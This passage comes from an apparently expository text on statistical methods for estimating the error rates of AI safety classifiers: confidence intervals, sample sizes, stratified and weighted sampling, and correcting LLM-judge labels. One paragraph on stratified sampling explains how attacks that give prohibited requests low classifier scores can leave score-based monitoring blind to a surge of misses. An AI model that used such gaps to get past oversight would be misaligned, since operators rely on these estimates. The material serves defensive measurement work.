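F1 doesn't follow a binomial distribution because it isn't a proportion of any set of texts. Anglin therefore uses a regularised bootstrap, which adds one imaginary case to each of the four cells of the table of true classes and verdicts, draws 2,000 new samples from the enlarged data, and takes the middle 95% of the F1 values as the interval. Because every kind of error occurs at least once in the enlarged data, the interval can't have zero width.

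To test this, Anglin simulated samples of 30 to 500 texts from populations in which 10% of texts belonged to the rarer class. With up to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it often fell short of 95%. Coverage for the regularised version was almost always at or near 95%. In the tests on simple proportions, adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures instead of one of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes dropped as low as 25% for small samples when the true proportion was high.

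That sensitivity is a reason for caution when prohibited requests are much rarer than 10%. If the sample contains only one or two, as in the running example, adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss would move the estimated recall much closer to 50%. Anglin did not test prevalence this low. An analyst with so few prohibited requests needs to collect more, whatever the method.

### The dispute over exact intervals

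Statisticians disagree about whether to use the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval. McGrath and Burke note that many regard it as the gold standard, while others find it too conservative unless the sample is quite large. Because *k* can only be a whole number, the chance of error changes in jumps. The method keeps that chance at or below 2.5% on each side, so it is usually lower, which puts coverage above 95%. Critics argue that a 95% interval with 98% coverage is wider than the user asked for. They prefer a method whose coverage is close to 95% on average, even if it falls below that at some true rates. Bai and Lam, by contrast, call an interval valid only if its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate, a standard that Clopper-Pearson meets and the Wald and Wilson intervals do not.

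For rare failures, that guarantee requires fewer extra samples than critics suggest. McGrath and Burke calculate that Clopper-Pearson needs samples about 40% larger than the other methods to reach a margin of error of 40% of the failure rate. At a rate of 0.1%, this means 34,000 requests, compared with 25,000 for Wilson. They appear to have measured the margin from the estimate to the upper end of the interval, which is the longer side. If the margin is half the interval's total width, Clopper-Pearson needs only about 27,000 requests.

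To claim that a classifier fails at most a certain percentage of the time, an operator needs only the upper limit of the interval. When failures are rare, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper limits are almost identical, as the table for 3,000 requests shows. The operator can therefore use the exact Clopper-Pearson limit, which has guaranteed coverage, without noticeably weakening the claim.

The two methods differ at the lower end, where Wilson's limit is higher. This makes its interval narrower, but it can also lead to false accusations. Suppose a vendor promises a false positive rate of at most 0.0057%, the true rate is exactly that, and a customer checks 3,000 legitimate requests. There is a 16% chance of at least one wrongful block, and whenever that happens, the whole Wilson interval lies above the promised rate. The customer would therefore have a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that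 the vendor had broken the promise, about six times the 2.5% that one end of a 95% interval is supposed to allow. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when a single interval will decide a dispute like this.

The critics' case is stronger when an analyst routinely reports many intervals just to describe the data, such as one for each of 50 topics every week. No decision then depends on any single interval, and a few dips in coverage matter less than the extra width of the intervals in every chart.

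*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) narrows the Clopper-Pearson interval until its average coverage is 95%, with the average weighted toward the rates the analyst considers likely. If the analyst rightly expects a rate near zero, the interval is shorter on average than Wilson's and has better coverage, but coverage may be poor if the expectation is wrong. An operator with a long record of similar classifiers can justify such an expectation more easily than one testing a new kind.

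### How many requests to label

An analyst can use the Wald formula to plan a sample even though it is a poor way to report one. Berlin rounds *z* up to 2, and treats 1 − *p* as 1 because *p* is small. The margin of error is then 2√(*p*/*n*). To keep it within a fraction *r* of the rate itself, the analyst sets 2√(*p*/*n*) = *rp* and solves for *n*:

*n* = 4 / (*r*²*p*).

For a margin of plus or minus 50% of the rate, *r* is 0.5 and the rule becomes 16/*p*.

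| False positive rate | Legitimate requests for ±50% | For ±25% | For ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Expected failures | 16 | 64 | 400 |

The other rows follow from the bottom one, because relative precision depends on the number of failures in the sample. A classifier that fails a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many requests for the same relative precision, and halving the margin takes four times as many. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for the newer Anthropic system, the rule gives 32,000 requests. A sample of 5,000 would contain two or three refusals on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none.

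The margin of error has to be relative to the failure rate, because a fixed margin can be meaningless when failures are rare. McGrath and Burke give the example of an analyst who plans for a margin of 4 percentage points when the true rate is 0.1%. The sample-size formula gives three requests, and the resulting Wald interval has a coverage of 0.3%. They recommend relative margins between 10% and 50%.

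Even then, the plan is only approximate. If a sample of 16,000 contains 16 failures, the exact interval runs from 0.057% to 0.162%, or from 43% below the estimate of 0.1% to 62% above it. The number of failures will also vary from sample to sample.

The formula also requires the analyst to guess the rate being measured. If the true rate is a tenth of the guess, the planned sample will contain one or two failures instead of 16. One solution, which Bai and Lam examine, is to fix the number of failures in advance and keep sampling until they occur. The sample size is then random, so the exact limits change slightly. If the sixteenth failure ends the search after *N* requests, the upper limit is about 24.7/*N*, compared with 26.0/*N* for a sample of fixed size. An analyst who uses the ordinary exact formula by mistake will therefore get an upper limit that is slightly too high, which is a cautious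 error. The method works only if the stopping rule is fixed in advance, because stopping when the interval happens to look good ruins its coverage.

The same formulas give the number of prohibited requests needed to measure a miss rate. Anglin calculates that 145 are enough to measure a miss rate of 10% to within 5 percentage points with an Agresti-Coull interval, and that 562 are needed for 2.5 points. Berlin's rule gives a similar number, 160, for the 5-point margin. This many prohibited requests can be hard to find. In the running example, a random sample would need about 290,000 requests to include 145 prohibited ones that the classifier judged.

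### Thresholds set on a sample

So far the threshold has been fixed before anyone drew the sample. In practice, operators often choose it as Berlin does, from the scores of a set of harmless requests. If they aim for a false positive rate of 5%, they set the threshold so that the rate in that set is 5%. The rate on new requests will differ, because they fitted the threshold to the requests that happened to be in that set.

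Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026), in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, measured how much a classifier's error rates vary across random splits of the same data. Their classifier looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that shows that a particular AI model wrote a text. They used 200 of 1,000 texts without a watermark to set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate, then measured the actual rate on the other 800. Over 20 random splits, the rate averaged 4.84% but ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 points. The share of watermarked texts that the classifier caught averaged 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

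Sampling error alone explains nearly all of the spread in the false positive rate. A 5% threshold set on 200 cases depends on the 10 highest scores, and theory predicts that the true rate at that threshold has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Measuring the rate on 800 cases adds noise, which raises the standard deviation to about 1.7 points. The small remaining difference is unsurprising with only 20 splits. Because all the splits came from the same 1,000 texts, the experiment leaves out any change in traffic between calibration and use, which would widen the range in a deployed system.

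The problem gets worse at the low rates that operators want, because fewer scores determine the threshold. If an operator aims for 0.1% using 5,000 harmless requests, the threshold depends on the top five scores, and the true rate will be between 0.03% and 0.2% in 95% of cases. Berlin corrects a small bias in thresholds chosen by rank. For a target of 0.1% and 50,000 harmless requests, the correction changes the rate by only about 0.6% of its value, while sampling error is about 28%. Only using more harmless requests reduces the sampling error.

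An operator who needs to keep the false positive rate below a limit can set a stricter threshold than the sample suggests. With 5,000 harmless requests, setting the threshold at the second-highest score instead of the fifth gives a 96% chance that the true false positive rate is below 0.1%, but it also causes more misses. To report the rate at the chosen threshold, an analyst should count the false positives in a sample that was not used to choose it, so that the binomial intervals apply.

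## Sampling traffic in which errors are rare

In the running example, 50 of the 997,050 requests the classifier allowed were misses. A random sample of 2,000 allowed requests contains 0.1 misses on average, and about 90% of such samples contain none. By the rule of three, a sample with no misses shows only that the day's traffic contained fewer than about 1,500. Since the classifier blocked 450 prohibited requests, 1,500 misses would mean a miss rate of 77%, while the true rate is 10%.

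Adding labels makes the estimate more precise, but only slowly. By Berlin's rule from the previous section, estimating the share of misses among allowed requests to within a fifth of its value would take about 2 million labels, twice the number of requests the classifier allowed. Even a company as large as Meta can estimate only an upper limit for kinds of violation that users view very rarely, according to its *prevalence metric*.

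Operators can do better by labelling more of the requests that look suspicious and then correcting for having done so.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and takes a random sample from each. Suppose there are *N* requests in total and *N<sub>h</sub>* in stratum *h*, and that reviewers label *n<sub>h</sub>* requests there and find that a share p̂<sub>h</sub> are misses. The estimate for the whole population weights each stratum by its size:

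p̂ = Σ (*N<sub>h</sub>*/*N*) p̂<sub>h</sub>

Its variance is approximately

Σ (*N<sub>h</sub>*/*N*)² *p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)/*n<sub>h</sub>*.

The estimate is unbiased because each p̂<sub>h</sub> is correct on average for its own stratum, and the operator knows each stratum's size exactly from the log. Operators usually define the strata by a model's score. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a poor model makes the estimate less precise but can't bias it, since a person decides every label.

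Suppose the top 1% of allowed requests by score (9,970 requests) holds 40 of the 50 misses. Reviewers label 1,800 of these requests and 200 of the other 987,080. On average, the 1,800 contain about seven misses, which scales up to an estimate of 39 in the top 1%, with an exact 95% interval from 16 to 80. The 200 almost certainly contain none, so the overall estimate is also 39, close to the true total of 50. A simple random sample of 2,000 could only have given an estimate of zero or a multiple of about 500.

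By the rule of three, however, 200 labels without a miss are compatible with a miss share of up to 1.5%, or about 14,800 misses in a stratum this large. This upper limit is ten times the limit from a simple random sample of the same total size. It depends almost entirely on the labels in the low-score stratum, and lowering it to 100 misses would take about 29,600 labels there, all without a miss.

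If the operator stratifies by the classifier's own score, a successful attacker's requests also land in this stratum, because an attack on the verdict works by getting a low score. Suppose 1,000 more prohibited requests get through with low scores. The true miss rate rises from 10% to 70%, but there is an 82% chance that the stratum's 200 labels still contain no miss. In that case, the estimate stays near 39 misses when the true number is 1,050. The usual interval runs only from about 13 to 65, because a stratum with no observed misses adds nothing to the estimated variance. A simple random sample of 2,000 would have an 88% chance of containing at least one miss. Stratifying by a separate model's score helps only if the attack doesn't fool that model too.

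### Dividing the labels among the strata

For a given set of strata, the division of *n* labels that minimises the variance is

*n<sub>h</sub>* = *n* × *N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>* / Σ *N<sub>k</sub>σ<sub>k</sub>*, where *σ<sub>h</sub>* = √(*p<sub>h</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>h</sub>*)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. When misses are rare, *N<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>* is approximately the square root of the stratum's size times the number of misses in it. In the example, this is about 630 for the top stratum and 3,142 for the rest, so the best plan puts 334 of the 2,000 labels in the top stratum. A request in the top stratum is about 400 times as likely to be a miss as one in the rest, but because of the square root, the best plan samples it only 20 times as often, while the 1,800/200 plan samples it almost 900 times as often.

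| Plan for 2,000 labels | Labels in top 1% | Labels in the rest | Standard deviation of estimated misses | Misses the rest could hold if reviewers find none there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 1,980 | 158 | 1,500 |
| Score-heavy | 1,800 | 200 | 223 | 14,800 |
| Neyman | 334 | 1,666 | 84 | 1,800 |

The score-heavy plan has the largest standard deviation because, in 0.2% of samples, one of the 200 labels turns out to be a miss and counts for 4,935 requests. In the other 99.8%, the estimate is usually closer to the truth than under the other two plans. An operator might reasonably prefer this plan for tracking the misses just below the threshold from week to week, provided the published figure covers only that stratum.

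Neyman allocation is difficult to apply because it depends on the miss rates that the sample is supposed to find. Wei and colleagues recommend a pilot in which reviewers label a fixed number of items in every stratum, add one imaginary violation and one imaginary non-violation to each stratum's counts, and use the resulting rates to allocate the remaining labels. In the Amazon paper *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring because estimating the variance within each stratum would itself take many labels.

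Which of them is right depends on how rare the failures are. Wei and colleagues tested their method on 1.7 million news comments. Of the comments that a simple keyword filter allowed, 4.1% were toxic. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling, while the worst saved none. On six Reddit forums, where 1.5% to 7% of visible comments were personal attacks, the savings ranged from 15% to 42%, even though the scoring model was trained on a different forum. At such rates, a pilot of 50 labels per stratum finds some violations. In the running example, it would find none four times out of five. The imaginary cases would then give both strata the same estimated rate, and the plan would divide the labels in proportion to stratum size. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro divide labels this way by default. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of 158, the same as a simple random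 sample.

*Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a paper on rare categories, similarly criticizes earlier label-saving methods for either starting from hundreds to thousands of labels or assuming a budget in the thousands. An operator with fewer labels can still plan with a guess, such as ten misses in the low-score stratum. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### Over-sampling blocked requests

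An operator can also stratify by verdict, sampling blocked and allowed requests separately. Precision depends only on blocked requests, which are a tiny part of a random sample, so labelling more of them easily improves the precision estimate. But recall, or one minus the miss rate, depends on both strata, and labelling more blocked requests leaves fewer labels for finding misses among the allowed ones.

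Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, worked out the trade-off for Yahoo Mail, which sorts incoming email into categories such as travel and invoices. Their "predicted positives", emails that the classifier assigns to a category, correspond to blocked requests. Let *k* be the number of predicted positives divided by the number of predicted negatives in the whole population. Let *π*₁ be the precision and *π*₀ the share of misses among predicted negatives. Then

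recall = 1 / (1 + *π*₀/(*kπ*₁)).

The over-sampling ratio *s* says how many times as likely reviewers are to label a predicted positive as a predicted negative. The interval for precision narrows steadily as *s* grows. The interval for recall is narrowest at

*s*\* = (1/*k*) √(Ω₀/Ω₁), where Ω = *π*/(1 − *π*).

In their illustrative example, reviewers label 5,000 random emails, of which the classifier had assigned 160 to the category. The estimated precision is 86.3%, give or take 5.3 points, and the recall is 56.1%, give or take 6.2. The optimal ratio for recall is 1.82. Putting these values into the formulas of Shang and colleagues gives the following margins of error for 5,000 labels:

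| Over-sampling ratio | Predicted positives labelled | Margin for precision | Margin for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 5.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 1.82 | 284 | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 1,242 | 1.9 points | 5.2 points |

Over-sampling barely narrows the margin on recall. That margin falls from 6.2 points to 4.8 without any over-sampling, because the stratified formula uses the true value of *k* from the log instead of estimating it from the sample. An operator who has already labelled a random sample can make this improvement without labelling any more data. Over-sampling narrows the margin on precision much more, which is why Shang and colleagues generally recommend it. They calculate that a classifier like this one needs 4,605 labels for a margin of 5 points on both figures. A plain random sample would need about 7,700.

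The same formula gives an optimal ratio of 7.8 for the running example, which means labelling only 15 blocked requests out of 2,000. Raising the ratio to 100 would put 174 labels on blocked requests and cut the margin of error for precision from about 25 points to 7, while leaving 8% fewer labels for allowed requests. This supports the advice to over-sample, but neither ratio makes recall measurable, because 2,000 labels would contain only about 0.1 misses on average. The intervals use a normal approximation, which needs at least five or ten cases in each cell of the table. Shang and colleagues checked the intervals on simulated data and found coverage between 92.7% and 96.1%, but even their hardest settings had about ten expected misses per sample.

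### Unequal probabilities

Stratified sampling gives every request within a group the same probability of selection. An operator can instead give each request its own probability, based on its score, and weight each label by the inverse of that probability. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, has two standard forms.

The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator applies when the operator makes *m* independent draws and may draw the same request twice. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the probability of drawing request *j* on any one draw, and let *y<sub>j</sub>* be 1 if it is a miss and 0 otherwise. The estimated total number of misses is

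(1/*m*) Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*, summed over the draws.

The average value of a single term is the sum over all requests of *p<sub>j</sub>* × *y<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>*. The probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the *y<sub>j</sub>*, which is the true total.

The Horvitz-Thompson estimator applies when no request can enter the sample twice. It uses the probability *π<sub>j</sub>* that request *j* is included in the sample, and estimates the total as Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*/*π<sub>i</sub>* over the sampled requests. It is unbiased because the inclusion probabilities cancel in expectation.

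This weighting corrects the 0.2% miss rate from the first section, where reviewers labelled every blocked request but only 2% of the allowed ones. Each allowed request in the sample should count 50 times, so the one miss that reviewers find on average counts as 50 misses. Together with the 450 correct blocks, this gives the right miss rate of 10%.

The cancellation works for any sampling probabilities, even those based on a poor score, as long as the operator records them and every miss has some chance of being sampled. If reviewers only see requests above a certain score, no weighting can recover the misses below it.

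If the score were the true probability that a request is a miss, the ideal chance of selection would be proportional to the square root of the score, for the same reason as in Neyman allocation. Real scores are rarely that well calibrated, so analysts raise the score to some power and tune the exponent. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this on six datasets, comparing its mean squared error with that of random sampling. On handwritten digits, with an error rate of 1% and 100 labels, weighting reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 7.8, while strata with proportional allocation alone did not reduce it. On a proprietary dataset with an error rate of 0.44% and 500 labels, the reduction was a factor of 4.2 with weighting, 2.6 with strata and 6.3 with both. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) also describes stratified sampling as less effective than weighting at reducing variance. The comparison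 depends partly on how the labels are divided among the strata, since Neyman allocation can also concentrate them on risky requests.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has run a system of this kind daily for over a year. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how it estimates the share of each day's views that go to content violating a given policy. Such content has got past the platform's enforcement, at least for a time, so the problem is much like finding misses among allowed requests.

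Each item *j* has *C<sub>j</sub>* views and a risk score *s<sub>j</sub>* from the platform's safety models. Its sampling weight is

*w<sub>j</sub>* = *C<sub>j</sub><sup>ν</sup>* (*s<sub>j</sub><sup>γ</sup>* + *ε*),

and its probability on each draw, *p<sub>j</sub>*, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With *ν* = 1 and *γ* = 0, the system samples in proportion to views alone. With both at 1, Pinterest's production setting, it samples in proportion to views times score. The constant *ε* is a floor that gives every viewed item some chance of selection even if its score is close to zero. Items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

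The system goes through the items once so that it doesn't have to hold tens of millions of them in memory. It draws a random number *U* between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −log(*U*)/*w<sub>j</sub>*, and keeps the *m* items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller results, so they are more likely to be kept. This method selects each item at most once, but for a population this large, the estimates are close to those from independent draws.

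A language model then labels the sampled items, which introduces errors of its own. With *Y<sub>i</sub>* as the label, the estimated share of violating views is

θ̂ = Σ(*C<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ(*C<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*).

The numerator estimates violating views and the denominator estimates all views. A ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased, but its bias shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. For the variance, Dobi and colleagues compute *e<sub>i</sub>* = *C<sub>i</sub>*(*Y<sub>i</sub>* − θ̂)/*p<sub>i</sub>* for each draw. Since these values sum to zero, their formula simplifies to

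Var(θ̂) ≈ Σ *e<sub>i</sub>*² / (*m*(*m* − 1) X̂²),

where X̂ is the average of *C<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*. The 95% interval is θ̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Like the Wald interval, it has zero width if the sample contains no violations, so the method is safe only when the sample reliably contains many.

The system stores each sampled item's views by country, page type and age of content, so the same sample also gives an estimate for each of these segments.

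### Effective sample size

Uneven weights reduce the amount of information in a sample. Pinterest's dashboards monitor this with a measure by the statistician Leslie Kish. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the weight of sampled item *i* in the estimate (here *C<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*), the effective sample size is

(Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*)² / Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*².

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all weights are the same, and it approaches 1 when a single item has nearly all the weight. For the 1,800/200 plan it is 204. The 1,800 labels in the top stratum add almost nothing to it, because each represents between five and six requests, while each of the other 200 represents 4,935. Applying the rule of three to 204 labels gives nearly the same upper limit as before, about 14,700 misses.

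Kish's formula measures only the precision lost to uneven weights and leaves out the precision gained by sampling where the misses are. The Neyman plan has an effective sample size of about 1,700, but it estimates total misses as precisely as a simple random sample of 7,000 would. A modest drop in effective sample size can therefore be worth accepting.

Pinterest's procedure for setting up a new policy tries to find that trade:

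1. The team decides how small a weekly change it needs to detect and guesses the prevalence *θ*₀. From these it derives the required half-width *h* of the daily interval, and a minimum effective sample size of about 1.96²*θ*₀/*h*².
2. It starts with *ν* = 1 and *γ* at 0 or 1, and sets the floor below the lowest score it has observed.
3. It runs both settings of *γ* for a few days and records the effective sample size, the number of violations in the sample and the width of the interval.
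4. It raises *γ* to get more violations, or lowers *ν* if a few heavily viewed items dominate, while keeping the effective sample size above the minimum. It stops at the smallest *γ* that yields enough violations.

In production, adding the score to the weights raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Absolute rates are confidential, and the paper does not give the corresponding interval widths. Its typical configurations use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% of the average level. That precision requires at least about 500 violations in each day's sample, which suggests that violating views make up at least 0.05% of the total even in the rarest of the three areas. Misses in the running example are a tenth as common, and few operators can label 100,000 requests a day.

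The other evidence is a simulation with 300,000 artificial items, 0.5% of which violate the policy. With 10,000 labels, moving from *γ* = 0 to *γ* = 1 made the interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores less accurate, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the interval widened by up to 63%. The number of violations in the sample fell, but the effective sample size hardly changed because the weights were about as uneven as before, so Pinterest monitors both.

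This simulation is a weak test of how sampling performs under attack. With the score distributions in the paper, a violating item has about a three-in-a-million chance of scoring below 0.1, so the roughly 1,500 violating items almost certainly include none that score that low. In the simulation with the least accurate scores, some violating items do get very low scores, but at random, whereas an attacker would aim for them.

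### One miss with a very large weight

A better score produces a better sample if the operator adjusts the sampling plan correctly, but it also tempts operators to neglect the requests it ranks low. Suppose an improved score puts 49 of the 50 misses in the top 1%, and the operator responds by labelling 1,990 requests there and ten elsewhere. If the last miss is among those ten, it counts for almost 99,000 requests. This possibility alone raises the standard deviation to 314, compared with 223 for the worse score and the 1,800/200 plan. The Neyman plan for the improved score still puts 1,175 of the 2,000 labels outside the top 1%, and its standard deviation is only 37.

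The operator would almost never see the problem in the data, because only one sample in 100,000 contains the last miss. Estimates from the other samples look stable from day to day. When the miss does appear, the estimate jumps to nearly 100,000, and the operator would naturally want to discard it as an outlier. Routinely discarding such estimates would introduce bias, since the method is unbiased only because rare, huge overestimates balance the usual slight underestimates.

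Pinterest's simulation shows the same effect when the exponent *γ* is too high. Raising *γ* from 1 to 4 increased the share of violations in the sample from 1.9% to 20%, but it also made the interval 2.9 times as wide. At *γ* = 4, the effective sample size was only about 1% of the number of labels. An operator who chose the setting that found the most violations would therefore have chosen the worst one.

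Reweighted estimates can also be badly wrong on real data. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured how often a language model writes insecure code. They sampled from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then reweighted each failure by how likely the original model was to produce it. On one task, the altered model never produced the particular failures that the original did. The reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the rate from direct counting, and its 95% interval ran only from 0.8% to 2% of that rate. On another task, a single rare failure dominated the estimate and made it 11 times too high. Reweighting worked well on tasks where the altered model produced nearly all of the original's failures, but Reichherzer and colleagues could check this only because they had the direct counts.

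Combining weights with strata gives some protection against a poorly aligned score. In the smallest dataset that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested, on breast cancer, sampling by such a score was slightly worse than random sampling, with a relative efficiency of 0.92, although the difference is about one standard error. Adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65. On one of the other datasets, however, strata reduced the efficiency from 3.4 to 2.2.

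A higher floor makes the estimate more reliable because it limits how much any one item can count. Pinterest's floor is meant to ensure that every item can be sampled, and a very small value is enough for that but barely limits the weights. In the running example, an operator could sample requests in proportion to their score plus the average score. Every request would then have at least half the chance of selection it has in a simple random sample, so with 2,000 labels no miss could count for more than about 1,000 requests. However badly the score failed, the estimate's standard deviation would be at most 1.4 times that of a simple random sample.

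## Correcting automated labels with human review

The sampling plans in the previous section all run short of human labels, but a language model can supply far more labels than people can. Pinterest uses one to label its daily sample of viewed content, and Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time. An automated labeller like this is called a judge. Judges make mistakes, so analysts usually have a judge label a large sample and people label a small one, then use the small sample to correct the result from the large one.

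This brings in a second set of error rates. The classifier's failures are what the analyst wants to measure. Let *θ* be the share of cases in which the classifier fails, such as the share of allowed requests that are misses. The judge is the instrument that detects those failures, and two numbers describe how well it works:

- The detection rate, *r*, is the share of real failures that the judge reports as failures.
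- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct verdicts that the judge reports as failures.

Most papers call *f* the judge's false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with the classifier's false positive rate. The two are unrelated. For example, researchers can use a judge with a low *f* to measure a classifier that blocks far too much.

### False alarms and rare failures

A judge can report a failure because there was one or because it raised a false alarm. The first happens with probability *rθ* and the second with probability *f*(1 − *θ*), so the share of cases it reports as failures, the measured rate *q*, is

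*q* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

Dobi and colleagues argue that false alarms matter much more than undetected failures when failures are rare. In their example, the classifier fails 0.1% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Real failures then contribute 0.09 percentage points to the measured rate and false alarms contribute 0.10, for a total of 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Undetected failures can lower the measured rate by at most 10% here, but false alarms raise it by about *f*/*θ*, the false alarm rate divided by the true failure rate, which grows without limit as failures become rarer. With this judge, the two errors cancel at a failure rate of about 1%. The measured rate is too high when failures are rarer than that and too low when they are more common.

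Misses in the running example are rarer still. If the same judge were applied to all 997,050 allowed requests, it would flag about 45 of the 50 real misses, along with 997 requests that were not misses. An analyst who counted every flagged request as a miss would calculate a miss rate of 70% instead of 10%.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a language model applied a written safety policy to two public datasets and disagreed with the human labels on 8% of items in one and 7% in the other. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer difficult cases than safety datasets do, but these rates are at least 70 times 0.1%. False alarm rates also depend on the model and prompt. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, the rates of five configurations spanned 7.2 percentage points, so the highest was at least 7.2%.

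### Subtracting the false alarms

Solving the equation for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the false alarms, and dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for undetected failures. In the example, (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

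The difficulty is that *r* and *f* are unknown and have to come from the human-labelled sample. Suppose that sample contains 1,000 correct verdicts. The judge will raise one false alarm among them on average, but the actual number varies, and the corrected rate varies with it:

| False alarms in 1,000 | Chance | Estimated *f* | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0.21% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.1% | 0.10% |
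| 2 | 18% | 0.2% | −0.01% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.3% or more | −0.12% or lower |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both samples. If the judge labels *N* cases, and people label *n*₀ correct verdicts and *n*₁ failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*N* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ + *θ*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*₁] / (*r* − *f*)².

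Adding judge labels shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on human labels. When failures are rare, the factor *θ*² makes uncertainty about *r* almost irrelevant, but uncertainty about *f* still counts in full. Pinterest therefore plans its human validation around the number of non-violating items.

Before using the formula, Lee and colleagues add imaginary cases, as the Agresti-Coull interval does. They add about two reported failures and two unreported cases to the judge's sample, and one correct and one incorrect judge label to each of the two human-labelled groups. This keeps *f* above zero even if the judge raised no false alarms among the human-labelled cases. Lee and colleagues also shift the centre of the interval slightly.

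Suppose the judge flags 0.19% of a million cases as failures. It also wrongly flags one of 1,000 verdicts known to be correct and detects 90 of 100 known failures. The 95% interval for the true failure rate then runs from zero to 0.30%. Nearly all of that width comes from estimating the false-alarm rate on only 1,000 correct verdicts. Random variation in the million judge labels adds only about 0.01 percentage points in each direction.

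Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the human labels, which is to label about (1/*q* − 1)√(*f*/(1 − *r*)) correct verdicts for every failure, or 53 to one in this example. The rule substitutes the measured rate for the true one. Here the measured rate is almost twice the true rate, so the best ratio is closer to 100 to one.

In simulations with 1,000 judge labels, 200 human labels, a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, the interval around the corrected rate had coverage close to 95%. An interval around the uncorrected rate had almost no coverage at most settings. The simulations included a true rate of zero, but the next lowest was 5%.

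An analyst could also ignore the judge and estimate the failure rate from a random human-labelled sample alone. Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected estimate has lower variance than this one, assuming unlimited judge labels. A judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures must be right at least 85% of the time to help at even the most favourable failure rate, and 99.9% of the time when the failure rate is 0.1%. When failures are rare, the judge's false alarm rate *f* must be below about *r*(2*r* − 1)*θ*, where *r* is its detection rate and *θ* is the failure rate. A judge that detects less than half of all failures therefore never helps, and one that detects 90% needs a false alarm rate below about 0.072% when the failure rate is 0.1%.

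Few judges meet even the looser requirement on subjective tasks. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found no rate at which any of them was accurate enough to beat human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Using the same judge rates elsewhere

The Rogan-Gladen correction works even if the human-labelled cases have a different failure rate from the traffic, because it uses those cases only to estimate the judge's accuracy on failures and on non-failures. An operator can therefore estimate *r* from failures collected in earlier incidents. This helps when failures are rare, since at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the correction remained unbiased when the true rate in the human-labelled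 sample was up to 50% higher or lower than in the test data, while several alternatives became biased.

All of this assumes that *r* and *f* are the same in both places. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the correction can fail when they differ. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge two language models' answers to biology questions. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as *r* − *f*, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Applying the same *r* and *f* to both models gave a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

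The same could happen when an operator compares a classifier with its updated version. The misses that remain after an update may be the hardest to recognise, for the judge as well as the classifier. This would lower *r* and make the update look better than it is.

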